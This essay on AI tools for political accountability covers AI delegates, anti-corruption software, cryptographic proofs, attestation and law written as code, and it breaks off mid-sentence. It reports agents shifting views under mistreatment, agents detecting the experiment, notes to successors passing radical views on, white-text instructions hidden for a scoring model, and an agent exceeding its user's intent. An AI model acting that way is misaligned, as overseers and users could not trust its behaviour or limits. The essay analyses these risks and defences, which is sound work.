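In *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay in his newsletter Free Systems, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall calls for tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see reality more clearly, understand trade-offs and contest power. He calls this "political superintelligence", but he doesn't expect a machine to settle politics, since many political conflicts are about values. He divides the work into three layers.

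Hall first argues that AI could do even more to inform voters than the printing press did, because the press made copies cheap and AI makes analysis cheap. He concedes that Europe took about two centuries to work through the upheavals that followed the press. He also accepts that AI is more centralised than print, because a company can alter a model remotely, which no one can do to a printed book.

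Current models can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. Hall's group found that the models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they had access to a lot of material on the party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. A ministry that publishes many clear, free press releases online might gain the same advantage over a newspaper whose investigations are behind a paywall.

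Hall's second layer is representation. Most voters don't have time to find out what their representatives do, which leaves those representatives free to follow their own ideology, do favours for special interests or be lazy. Hall would give every citizen an AI delegate to follow council and school board meetings, flag decisions that affect its user, track what elected officials do between elections and suggest how to vote. It could also file comments on proposed regulations and claim benefits.

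At the agency with 50,000 claims, such a delegate could help the honest claimant whose payment stopped by finding the relevant rule, drafting her challenge and sending it the same afternoon. She would still need someone at the agency with the authority to change the decision, but she wouldn't lose because she missed a deadline.

Hall's third layer is governance, meaning rules that bind the AI companies themselves. Without such rules, clever voters and faithful delegates would still depend on infrastructure that a few private firms own. He doesn't think the constitutions these firms write for their own models are enough. He suggests a convention at which companies, researchers, civil society and governments would negotiate binding limits. A company could also promise to give outside reviewers the power to halt its work, provided its competitors do too, an arrangement Hall compares to arms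 control.

Hall calls this layer the hardest and most speculative, and admits that no current pressure on the companies is strong enough to bring it about. He discloses consulting income from Meta, among others, so he has some personal stake in the industry, although the limits he proposes would presumably apply to Meta too.

### Three tests of AI delegates

Hall's own experiments give good reason to think that delegates aren't ready. With the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen, he tested whether an AI agent's stated political views change with the work it does. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes how, in each of 3,680 sessions, the researchers told an agent that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and asked it to summarise a technical document. They used models from three companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

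The researchers varied four conditions and tested every combination:

- The manager either accepted the work quickly with clear feedback or rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong.
- Pay was equal, or it was unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a bias towards a system that humans operated.
- The manager was either respectful or curt.
- Half of the agents heard that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

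Each agent then answered a survey on a scale from 1 to 7. Repeated rejection made agents more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in, and the effect was largest for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Pay and the manager's manners made little difference. The average shift was small, at roughly 2% to 5% of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the strongest reaction, shifted by 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a medium to large effect. A small shift on the scale can be this large in standard deviations if a model's answers barely vary from one session to the next.

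In a follow-up of 320 sessions, agents wrote notes for future versions of themselves, as AI systems already do to carry lessons from one task to the next. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but agents that read notes from the repeatedly rejected workers expressed more radical views, even though their own work was easy. One Gemini agent advised its successor to look for "mechanisms of recourse or dialogue", which is similar to what lawyers want for benefit claimants.

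Hall and his colleagues think the agents were adopting the persona of a mistreated worker, and they don't claim that the agents have convictions. Some agents also showed signs of detecting the experiment. The results were still awaiting publication when ThePrint covered them in *Overworked AI agents are turning ‘Marxists’*. More importantly for delegates, the study measured the agents' statements, and nobody yet knows whether they would have acted differently. A delegate that reads council minutes for years does repetitive work, but no manager keeps rejecting its summaries, so the effect may not carry over. The finding about notes is more worrying, because a delegate would need a long memory to be very useful, and few people would check what was in it.

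In another experiment, Hall asked AI for advice on shareholder votes. The recommendations matched those of professional advisers quite well, but he could easily flip them by slightly rewording a proposal. Recommendations can also change when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that a communications consultancy asked several models, at different times and places, the same questions about contested shareholder votes. In 38% of the contests, the same model changed its recommendation at least once.

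If millions of voters rely on a few AI models, the people who draft a council motion can test different wordings on those models before publishing one. Human voters are also sensitive to wording, but no politician can privately test a motion on the exact electorate that will vote on it.

In the last experiment, Hall created a group of AI agents with different goals and asked them to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, but the agents achieved almost nothing of substance. This counts against the idea that AI delegates could soon negotiate laws for their users. It is much weaker evidence about whether delegates can watch a council meeting, because that requires no agreement with other agents.

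Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so some of the weaknesses may have shrunk. The results still suggest that people should trust delegates to find and explain things long before they trust them to vote. Hall wants to start where failure would do little harm, such as school board meetings.

### What happens when someone is watching

The hopeful case needs evidence that officials behave differently when the public knows more about them. Hall relies on a well-known study of American newspapers by Snyder and Strömberg, *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010). Newspaper markets often cross congressional district borders. If most of a paper's readers live in one district, its editors have reason to cover that district's representative, but if the readers are spread across five, no representative gets much attention. Snyder and Strömberg could therefore compare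 representatives who received more or less coverage for reasons that had little to do with their conduct.

Voters in well-covered districts knew more about their representatives, and those representatives worked harder for them. They appeared more often as witnesses at congressional hearings and voted less reliably with their party, and their districts received more federal money. The study is strong evidence that scrutiny can change what politicians do, but weaker evidence about corruption, since a representative can secure a lot of federal money without being especially honest.

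AI delegates may not influence officials the way newspapers do. When a newspaper prints a story, thousands of people read it on the same morning, and the politician knows they have. A delegate that tells each user something different, in private, might inform people just as well without frightening anyone in office. Tools that help someone publish a finding are probably the most likely to change officials' behaviour. They may be badly needed, because by Bhuvan's figure roughly a third of American newspapers have closed since 2005.

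Köbis, Starke and Rahwan argue in *The promise and perils of using artificial intelligence to fight corruption* (2022) that the effect of an anti-corruption tool also depends on who runs it. Tools run by governments can consolidate existing power and create new opportunities for corruption, whereas tools run by citizens, journalists and campaign groups could give the public a new way to keep officials in check.

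Brazil has had both government and volunteer tools. The federal government runs Alice, a program that scans public purchasing, and the auditors who follow up its alerts can demand documents that volunteers could not get. But the state decides what Alice examines, as the Chinese state did with Zero Trust, and a government could use such a tool to examine its rivals' contracts and ignore its allies' contracts.

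In 2016 a group of Brazilians crowdfunded a project called Operação Serenata de Amor, whose program, Rosie, flagged suspicious expense claims by members of the lower house of Congress, such as meals that cost far more than usual. Volunteers checked some of the claims and complained to the house, and Rosie posted suspicious cases on Twitter so the public could look into them. Some members paid money back. The volunteers couldn't compel anyone to reply, though, and Rosie could examine the claims only because Congress published them.

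*Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an AI tool that a member of the public in Estonia built to look for mistakes in draft laws. It flagged a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the state about €2 million a month. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, then encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check its bills. A drafting error that nobody has a strong reason to defend is about the easiest kind of finding for a government to accept, and a tool that exposed a bribe would probably be less welcome.

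Citizens can also use AI to check whether a powerful body follows its own published rules. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) advises large investors on how to vote at company meetings. *Beyond Bias* reports that a model given the firm's guidelines reached the same recommendation as ISS on 75% of shareholder proposals. When a company had hired a governance consultant, the model was more likely to support a proposal that ISS opposed, as ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor* explains. Managers nearly always oppose shareholder proposals, so this pattern suits them. The researchers don't claim that consultants buy favourable advice, and some of the disagreements must be the model's mistakes. Still, campaigners could run similar comparisons on planning decisions or parole hearings, wherever the rules and outcomes are public.

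### What Indian villagers did without AI

In the 1990s the Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan, an organisation of peasants and labourers in the Indian state of Rajasthan, began to check public records by reading them aloud at hearings open to the whole village. It obtained the accounts of local public works, including lists of who had supposedly worked and what they had earned. People recognised the names of neighbours who had died or moved away, and heard about wages they had never received and buildings nobody had built.

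The campaign helped win India's Right to Information Act of 2005. A law passed the same year guaranteed paid work to rural households and required village assemblies to audit the projects it funded. These checks became known as social audits. Reports have repeatedly found that the authorities recover much less money than the auditors identify as missing, but the audits showed that people with little schooling could find fraud that official inspectors had missed or ignored.

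A language model could have sped up part of this work. It could check ten thousand payment lists overnight and find that the same person was listed as digging two wells on the same day in villages 100 kilometres apart. It could also translate the accounts into the languages that villagers speak. But checking whether a record is true often requires someone with first-hand knowledge. Comparing records would not expose a forged list that had no such contradictions, while any villager could see that there was no well. Similarly, the claimant with a stranger's earnings in her file could tell that they were not hers.

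The hearings also brought people together. Someone who discovers alone that an official has stolen her wages may be afraid to complain, but she is in a much stronger position if 200 neighbours heard the same list and the official had to listen too. An app that sent each villager a private alert would lack much of what made the audits work.

### Wrong accusations and private lives

AI can help reporters find corruption by narrowing down the records they need to check, though it will also flag honest people. Suppose a city publishes 10,000 contracts, of which 50 are corrupt, and a program flags 40 of those along with 2% of the honest ones. Only about one in six of the 239 flagged contracts is corrupt, so publishing the whole list as a register of crooks would wrong roughly 200 honest suppliers. But if a reporter needs two hours to check a contract, she could get through the list in about 480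 hours, whereas checking all 10,000 contracts would take her 20,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work.

The same arithmetic applies when the secret police search for plotters, but they can arrest everyone on the list. A newspaper that printed unchecked accusations would lose its reputation and might be successfully sued for libel. People who post anonymously on social media have less to lose, and with AI they can now produce accusations at almost no cost. If many of these are false, guilty officials will find it easier to dismiss a true one as another AI mistake.

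Bhuvan suggests having the model check its own work or asking a second model to confirm the result. This catches some errors, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi explain that developers train these models to do well on average, at the expense of worse results in rare situations. The models may also give no sign that a situation is rare. A model could therefore misjudge an unusual payment by a small town, which might be fraud or might be for repairs after a bridge collapse.

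AI tools that help the public scrutinise the state also make ordinary people's privacy harder to protect. Software that links a lobbyist to his clients can also link a nurse's salary to her address and her divorce. Court files and planning objections have long been public in many places, but the effort of searching them gave people some protection, which AI removes. A sensible rule would be to expose people in proportion to their power, so that a minister's expenses are public but a claimant's are not. However, a ban on private searches would be difficult to enforce, so officials would probably have to leave some details out of published records.

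An agent may also go further than its user intended. In an article shared by Moskovitz (2026), Daniel Stone argues that governments shouldn't have to clean up after AI agents that break in. His example is an OpenAI agent working on a question about public spending. A citizen who asks an agent to find out how public money was spent could be in serious trouble if it goes beyond public records.

### Who gets the good tools

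Karpathy estimated in October 2026 that about six billion people have barely interacted with a language model and another one to two billion use free tools for basic tasks, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He also estimated that about 20 million people use the strongest publicly available models professionally, and that only around 5,000 have access to agents that can do years of work in weeks. If scrutinising the powerful required the best AI, very few people could do it.

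Examining most public records probably doesn't require the best AI models. Bhuvan argues that even an old model such as Gemini 2.5 is good enough for most everyday uses, and that models anyone can download are, by some estimates, less than a year behind the best. One volunteer with a cheap model can also publish her findings for people who have never used one, as Rosie's creators did. A lack of time, local knowledge or fluency in a widely spoken language could exclude more people than the price of the software.

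Unequal resources matter more when citizens use AI to speak to the government than when they use it to read. According to a 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment, if any well-funded interest group can automate participation at no extra cost, participation is effectively abolished. A company that wants a planning rule changed could send 10,000 different letters, each apparently from a worried resident. Chris Schmitz, a researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, would limit every citizen to one submission. That could work for a consultation if the government can verify that participants are real people without collecting even more data about its critics.

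Requests for information are hard to ration in the same way. In ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, the host, Jordan Schneider, says that he filed one American freedom-of-information request in seven years and then five in two weeks. His guest, Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former chief information officer, expects AI to flood governments with such requests. He would respond by redesigning public services so that AI agents can use them directly, without adding obstacles. An agency that published its records in a usable form would get fewer requests for them. But an agency with something to hide could use the flood of requests as an excuse to delay all of them, including reporters' requests for important documents.

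Governments can use AI to handle large volumes of public responses. The British government says that its tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In Fort Collins, Colorado, the Carnegie article reports, AI helped the city engage with more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. Officials who would once have read a small sample of responses can now take account of them all, as long as the software doesn't leave out unusual but valid objections.

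### Whose side is the delegate on?

Hall asks what would happen if a user told their AI delegate to file a complaint against the company that built it. The company can change the delegate's behaviour at any time, and the user might never notice if the complaint were slightly weaker than it should have been. Hall wants delegates to have something close to a fiduciary obligation, like the duty of a lawyer or trustee to put the client's interests first, along with technical safeguards that would reveal a breach.

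Competition partly addresses this problem. She could use one company's model to complain about another, or run a downloaded model on a computer that no AI company controls. This should work for an ordinary complaint, but it would work less well if she opposed something that all the large developers wanted, such as weaker rules on AI, because the owner of every commercial delegate would share that interest. Even a downloaded model has tendencies from its developer's training.

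Farrell and Shalizi are sceptical of this style of argument. They cite Hall among writers who suggest that AI could bring about the age of reason imagined by the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, and they think such sweeping forecasts are more likely to mislead intelligent people than to guide public action. They see AI as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracy, simplifies a complicated world so that large numbers of people can deal with it. They expect it to ease some problems, worsen others and create new ones, as those earlier inventions did.

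This criticism also applies to the confident pessimists, since Farrell and Shalizi are just as doubtful about predictions of authoritarian mind control. It weakens Hall's title more than his practical proposals, because his experiments are the kind of close study Farrell and Shalizi call for. It doesn't apply to Rosie or the Estonian error-finder, which don't depend on any theory of how AI will develop.

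All of these tools need access to records. The benefits agency can't publish 50,000 claimants' files for anyone's model to search, and it has good reasons to keep part of its fraud rule secret. Outsiders would therefore need a way to check, without seeing the files, whether it chose those 1,000 people by the rule.

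## Proving that official decisions followed a fixed rule

Kroll and colleagues argue that an agency can prove to outsiders that it followed a rule fixed beforehand without showing them the rule or its own files. Their main example is the American diversity visa lottery, which grants permanent residence to 50,000 people a year. Some applicants suspect the State Department of picking favourites, and winners may face reprisals from people who assume they secretly helped the United States. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management also led the department to report wrong results. The department can't settle these doubts by publishing its records, because applicants don't want others to know that they applied.

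### Why code and tests are not enough

Suppose the benefits agency published all its code and files anyway. Its program flags any claim with a high enough risk score and picks about 100 more at random, so that no one who cheats can be sure of avoiding detection. Anyone who reran the program would get a different random 100, so they couldn't tell whether the program or an official had chosen the original ones. The visa lottery's software appeared to have this flaw when Kroll and colleagues examined it, because it took its random numbers from the computer's operating system.

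The published code may also differ from the code in use. In many cases, American election officials have run updated, uncertified voting software instead of the version inspectors approved. If a program learns from each new case, its rule will have changed by the time anyone has read it.

Testing can't cover enough cases. If a claimant's file has 60 yes-or-no entries, there are 2⁶⁰ possible files, and a tester who tried a million a second would need more than 36,000 years to try them all. A sample of a few thousand could reveal a broad bias, such as one against single mothers, but it would almost certainly miss a line of code aimed at one person. Kroll and colleagues point out that a postcode, a gender and a month of birth can be enough to identify someone. A manufacturer can also write software that passes the test and behaves differently afterwards, as Volkswagen did with its engines.

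### Sealing the rule

Kroll and colleagues start with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope that the agency hands over before it makes any decisions. The agency creates the commitment with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). Changing one comma in the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

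The agency takes the file m, attaches a long random number k called the opening key, and hashes the two together:

c = H(m ‖ k)

The agency publishes the commitment c and keeps the file m and the opening key k secret. If it later reveals them, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the file hasn't changed since the agency published c. Without the key, a neighbour could guess the file's contents by hashing "under review" and "not under review" and seeing which one matched c.

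A commitment alone proves little, because the agency could have sealed gibberish or could claim to have lost the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court should then assume the missing evidence would have hurt the agency, as American courts can when a party destroys evidence, but this would help only if someone went to court. Even if the agency has honestly sealed both a rule and a list of names, the two commitments don't show that the rule produced the names.

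### Proving it without opening the envelope

A zero-knowledge proof can supply that link. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which one is red. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he has good reason to believe her, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

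Software translates the agency's rule into a long list of equations made of additions and multiplications, and the agency proves that it has hidden values that satisfy all of them. One widely used type of proof, the SNARK, encodes the equations so that if even one is false, a check at a single random point will almost certainly fail. Because one point is enough, the proof stays short even if the calculation is long. In many SNARKs the point has to stay secret, because anyone who knew it could forge proofs. Several institutions can generate it jointly, and forgery remains infeasible as long as at least one of them destroys its share.

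### The benefits agency, step by step

For each decision, Kroll and colleagues use three commitments: A to the rule, B to the case data and C to the outcome. The benefits agency could apply the procedure as follows.

1. Before any claims arrive, the agency seals its rule R and a random number s₁. It publishes both commitments, A = H(R ‖ k) and S = H(s₁ ‖ k′), in an official gazette, so that everyone can see the date.
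2. When it has put together the file xᵢ for claim number i, it adds a commitment Bᵢ to a public log. The claimant gets a receipt with her claim number, a copy of her file and its opening key.
3. Once the log contains all 50,000 claims, an outside body draws another random number, s₂, in public. The agency combines s₁ and s₂ into a seed s by a fixed formula.
4. The program works out each outcome, yᵢ = R(xᵢ, s, i), which is either "review" or "no review". The agency logs a commitment Cᵢ to the outcome and sends the claimant the key that opens it.
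5. The agency publishes a zero-knowledge proof πᵢ that these commitments fit together, meaning that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed file and the seed, gives the sealed outcome.

The receipt goes a little beyond Kroll and colleagues, who propose publishing the proofs or giving them to the people concerned.

The program uses the seed s and each claim's number to calculate a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and it selects the claim if the result is below 0.002. This adds about 100 claims to those with high scores. Rerunning the program with the same seed always selects the same claims.

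The public draw is necessary because an agency that chose the whole seed itself could cheat. An official who wanted claim 31,407 reviewed would need to try only about 500 seeds on average to find one that selected it, which takes a computer less than a second. Outside sources of randomness have problems too. The US standards institute NIST publishes fresh random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust them because NIST once issued a random-number standard in which the National Security Agency had very likely planted a back door. Physical draws can be biased, as the 1969 American draft lottery was. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend mixing several sources.

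The claimant, who never sees the rule, can now check that her key opens Bᵢ to the file she was sent, that Cᵢ opens to the outcome in her letter, and that the proof is valid. She would need software for this, preferably from a charity or a newspaper rather than the agency.

Journalists and campaigners can check every proof without opening any files, and confirm that all 50,000 refer to the same A. A court can also order the agency to open A in private. The judge then knows that she is reading the rule the agency used, and that nobody replaced a discriminatory rule with a harmless one after the lawsuit was filed.

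An official who wanted to add 40 names by hand couldn't produce valid proofs for them, because the rule gives "no review" for those files. He couldn't alter the files either, since the agency committed to them before the draw.

A rule that selects every claim above a fixed score treats each claim separately, but a rule that selects the 1,000 highest scores needs one large proof covering all the claims, and it creates a new way to cheat. Kroll and colleagues warn that the operator of the visa lottery could insert entries that belong to no real applicant. At the benefits agency, an official could invent 50 claims with very high scores to push a friend's claim from 990th place to 1,040th, and so out of the review, and the proof would still be valid. Methods from research on secure voting can show that no one has added fake entries, but they are technically demanding.

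The agency could also prove facts about the rule itself. For example, it could show that gender made no difference by having the program decide each case twice, once with the claimant's gender reversed, and proving that the outcomes match. Other entries, such as part-time work, could still stand in for gender. Kroll and colleagues stress that policymakers must decide what counts as unfair before anyone can prove that a rule avoids it.

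### A log that nobody can quietly edit

The agency could undo much of this if it could rewrite the log without being noticed. An append-only log makes such changes detectable. Software hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. Altering any entry changes this final hash, so anyone who saved an earlier final hash can detect the change. When the agency adds new entries, it can prove that the longer log still contains everything in the shorter one.

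This structure also lets the agency show a claimant that her entry is among the 50,000 by sending her only about 16 hashes, because halving 50,000 about 16 times leaves one.

An agency could still show the claimant one version of the log and journalists another. To detect this, outsiders need to compare the final hashes of their copies, which is easy if a newspaper prints the hashes. They also can't learn from the log anything the agency never entered in it.

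### Secret laws and sealed court orders

Some parts of the state keep much more secret than a benefits agency does. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) describes a system in which officials could prove to the public that their secret records comply with secret rules. Officials couldn't back-date a record, and even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal its contents. In one variant, an agency would have to pay a fee for breaking a rule, and the public still wouldn't learn what was in the record. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) apply a similar combination of commitments and proofs to economic mechanisms such as auctions, whose operators may want to hide the rules.

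With such a system, the people in Kafka's story would no longer have to trust that the nobles follow the laws, but they still wouldn't know what the laws were. If a secret law allowed officials to collect whatever they thought useful, they could always prove that they had complied. The commitment is more valuable later, when a court or a new government opens the law and can be sure that nobody has rewritten it.

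*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) deals with a more ordinary kind of secrecy. American investigators who want someone's emails usually need a judge's order, which they take to a technology company. The judge often seals the order and forbids the company to tell its customer. In 2016 Google received 27,850 such requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. The seals should be temporary, but courts forget about many of them. Abuse can also go unnoticed. A Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

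In the proposed system, a judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it on a public log, along with at least the date the seal expires. After that date, anyone can ask the court to unseal the order. The investigators post a commitment to their request and a proof that it names the same account as the judge's order. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over and a proof that it gave no more than the order allowed. A forged order would have no matching entry from a judge, so a company that checked the log would refuse it.

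Even from these entries, a criminal in a quiet district might learn that the local judge has approved surveillance and guess who the target is. Investigators could therefore prove that their request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without showing which one.

The courts could also publish national totals without revealing any judge's figures. A judge who signed seven orders would split the number into 12 random-looking shares that add up to seven, and send one to each of 12 appeal courts. Each appeal court would add up the shares it received, and the 12 sums would add up to the national total. No one could work out an individual judge's number unless all 12 courts were compromised.

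Frankle and colleagues built the main parts and measured them on a computer with 16 processor cores. Each proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking a simple proof took a few milliseconds, and hiding the request among 1,000 orders raised that to about a third of a second. When figures from 1,000 judges were added up, the appeal courts' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds. Harder calculations, such as counting the judges who had signed more than ten orders, took tens of minutes with about 250 judges.

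These results show that a national court system could handle the calculations, but not that judges would use the method. The researchers simulated all the courts on one machine with invented data, and real courts that forget to unseal orders might also forget to log them.

### What it costs to prove a decision

Proving that the benefits agency followed a simple fraud rule should take about as much computation as a proof about a surveillance request. Most of the computation in Frankle and colleagues' proofs is hashing, and the agency would need similar hashes to link each proof to a claimant's file. Adding up points for 30 facts about the claimant would take little extra computation, provided that the secret part of the rule is a table of points and thresholds.

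If each proof took a minute to produce, one computer would need about 35 days for 50,000 claims, and 35 computers would need about a day. An outsider with one laptop could check all the proofs in about four minutes, at five milliseconds each. The proofs would take up only 14 megabytes.

Proofs are harder for AI models because the models do far more arithmetic. A small neural network with 10,000 parameters, the numbers it learns from data, performs roughly 10,000 multiplications for each case. A language model with 30 billion parameters performs roughly 30 billion for each word or part of a word it processes. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, judges that proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters still take too much time and memory to be practical. He notes that researchers have produced proofs for selected neural networks,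 but that the time and memory required depend heavily on the network's design, the length of the text and how the system represents numbers.

Bicakci gives no timings, so his judgement doesn't establish an exact size limit. Scorecards, decision trees and very small networks look practical for an agency that has to prove every decision, while large language models don't. For models in between, an agency would have to measure how long proofs take on its own system. It could accept a proof that took hours if it had to prove only a few disputed decisions, but then outsiders couldn't check the undisputed ones. Agencies therefore have a good reason to use a simple rule wherever it works nearly as well as a large model.

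### Trusting the chip

An agency that does need a large model can use attestation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the computer's operating system can't read or change. The processor hashes the program and settings it has loaded, and signs the hash with a key that ultimately depends on the chip's manufacturer. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can compare the signed hash with the approved program's hash. This avoids the computation needed to prove every multiplication, though protected memory slows the model by an amount that depends on the workload.

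Bicakci's design is for a public research funder that uses a language model to help score applications. The funder wants to keep its scoring guide secret, because applicants who knew it would tailor their applications to the model, but rejected applicants want to know that the funder used the approved model on the text they sent. When the funder adopts the policy, it records hashes of the model, its instructions and the scoring guide in a public log.

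For each application, the system hashes the original file, then makes a cleaned version and hashes that too. Cleaning is necessary because an applicant could hide instructions to the model in the document, for example in white text asking for the highest score. The system records anything suspicious it finds. The model then scores the cleaned text inside the protected memory. Before the result leaves that memory, the system signs a bundle containing both hashes, the processor's report on the loaded program, the time and the scores.

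An auditor who has the bundle can check that the approved model produced those scores and that nobody changed them later. The applicant could hash her own copy of the application to check that the funder evaluated the right file. A human panel still makes the final decision, and the bundle doesn't show how carefully the panel members read the material.

Bicakci presents a design but doesn't test it, and he acknowledges how little it would guarantee. A biased model would still produce valid bundles. Attackers may be able to extract secrets from the protected memory by measuring its timing or power use, and a hostile state might be able to forge the processor's signature. Because the design relies on trusted hardware, it matters who holds the hardware keys. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust.

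The design also seems to let an official pick the result he wants. Language models often give different scores for the same text, so an official could run an application five times and keep only the bundle he liked, and its signature would still be genuine. The funder could prevent this by making the system log the start of every run before anyone sees the scores.

### Checking the action instead of the agent

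Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs both show how a program reached its result. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) instead suggests requiring evidence before an AI agent does anything serious, without monitoring its reasoning. Society already treats doctors this way, requiring a valid registration to prescribe a controlled drug but not monitoring their thoughts.

At the benefits agency, an AI agent could analyze a claim in any way, but it couldn't stop a payment itself. It would have to send a request to a separate gatekeeper program, which would issue a random identifier for that one action and list the evidence required. The agent might need a signed statement from the tax office about the claimant's earnings, another from a caseworker who had read the file, and a third confirming that the claimant had received notice. Each statement would include the identifier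 and an expiry time, so the agent couldn't reuse an old one or use one from another case. The gatekeeper would check the signatures, apply a fixed policy, refuse the request if anything was missing, and log every decision.

Salfeld-Nebgen also calls these statements attestations, although they certify facts about the world rather than identifying a program as a processor's attestation does. His approach works with a model of any size, since nobody has to prove what happened inside it. It is less suitable for large numbers of routine decisions because collecting the statements takes time. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through a series of permitted steps. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working prototype and illustrates it with software releases and medical prescriptions, but it would be much harder to use reliably in a benefits agency, where caseworkers with hundreds of cases may sign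 without reading.

### False files and a bad rule

If every part of the procedure works, outsiders know that the agency fixed one rule beforehand and applied it to every case in the log, but not whether the rule is lawful or the programmers translated the law correctly.

The proofs also don't show whether the files are true, only that the outcomes follow from them. The agency could commit to the file that contains a stranger's earnings, apply the rule correctly and publish a valid proof that the claimant belongs under review. Evidence from independent sources helps only if those sources are right. As Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges, the gatekeeper can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. Someone still has to check the files against people's actual circumstances.

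For this claimant, the most useful part of the receipt is therefore the copy of her file. It shows her the mistake, and the commitment prevents the agency from quietly correcting the file later and denying the mistake. But officials may treat a valid proof as an answer to her complaint, which would leave her worse off than if they had no proof.

### Decisions kept off the record

An official can also avoid the system by ordering reviews by letter. If he orders 50 this way without entering them in the log, and stops the payments by hand, all the published proofs remain valid because they concern other people. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone can't ensure that a log matches real events.

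The people who receive the letters could expose him by looking for their reviews in the log. If each of them independently checks with a probability of 2%, the chance that nobody checks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one check is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If each person has a 10% probability of checking, the overall chance rises to about 99.5%. A checking rate just under 6% is enough for a 95% chance.

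These figures are encouraging because an official planning 50 secret reviews would face a serious risk even if nearly everyone ignored the log. But the calculation assumes that all 50 people are equally likely to check and decide independently. An official could pick people who don't speak the language well or have no internet access. If each of them has a 0.2% chance of checking, the chance that at least one does falls to about 10%. And if all 50 rely on the same advice charity, which either checks for everyone or for no one, the chance of a check is no higher than it would be with one person.

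The calculation also counts a check as a success even if it leads to nothing. A check has an effect only if the claimant understands that a missing entry is suspicious and someone believes her when she reports it. If only a quarter of checks lead to a complaint that anyone takes seriously, the 64% drops to about 22%.

On the same assumptions, an official who targets a single critic faces only a 2% risk of being caught, because only one person might check the log. A critic who already distrusts the agency is probably much more likely to check, though. The agency could encourage everyone to check by printing a log number on each letter, with a phone number for verifying it. The AI delegates that Hall proposes could also do the checking well, since looking up a number requires no political judgement.

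A better remedy is to make unlogged decisions ineffective. If the payment system cannot stop a payment without a valid log entry, the official's letter has no effect unless he can also bypass that system. Auditors can check for this by comparing the log with the bank records. If the log shows 1,000 reviews and the bank records show 1,050 stopped payments, 50 are unexplained, even if no claimant has checked anything.

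Secret surveillance is much harder to catch this way, because the targets receive no letter and lose no money. None of them will check, however many there are. A company can report investigators who ask for data without a logged order, and the investigators can report a company that hands over too much. If the two collude, Frankle and colleagues rely on a judge to demand the log entries when the data is used as evidence at trial. That safeguard would not cover data that investigators never use in court.

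## Writing law as code that can be checked

An agency can seal its rule, log every case and publish valid proofs, and still pay people the wrong amount because a programmer misread the statute. Errors in such programs can be expensive. More than half of Canada's civil servants had problems with their pay under Phoenix, an automated payroll system. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) reports that the government expected Phoenix to save $70 million a year but instead faced $2.2 billion in unplanned costs.

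Some laws are already close to being programs. Rules on income tax, family benefits and pensions calculate an amount from facts about a person, usually with little need for judgement. Researchers call this computational law, and they have made progress in turning it into code that lawyers can read and computers can check.

### From statute to specification

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes how French administrations usually write such programs. Lawyers turn the statute into a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers write code from that, often without looking at the statute again. In interviews at one administration, the researchers learned that the specification was often too vague, so programmers spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what it meant. Mistakes can enter at either step, and the lawyers can't read the finished code to find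 them.

Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed with lawyers, puts the code for each paragraph of law directly beneath that paragraph. A lawyer and a programmer write the code together. Catala also follows the usual order of a statute, which states a general rule first and adds exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Most programming languages work best if the programmer lists the special cases first.

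Suppose the benefits agency has to apply two short articles. Article 1 gives every claimant $300 a month. Article 2 makes an exception for claimants with three or more children, who receive $400. In slightly simplified Catala, the code would be:

```
# Article 1
scope MonthlyBenefit:
  definition amount equals $300

# Article 2
scope MonthlyBenefit:
  exception definition amount
    under condition number_of_children >= 3
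    consequence equals $400
```

The word "exception" gives the second definition priority over the first. If parliament repeals Article 2, the programmer deletes the lines beneath it and leaves the rest alone.

Behind this syntax is a form of logic in which a general rule holds unless something overrides it. Catala translates each rule into an expression of the form

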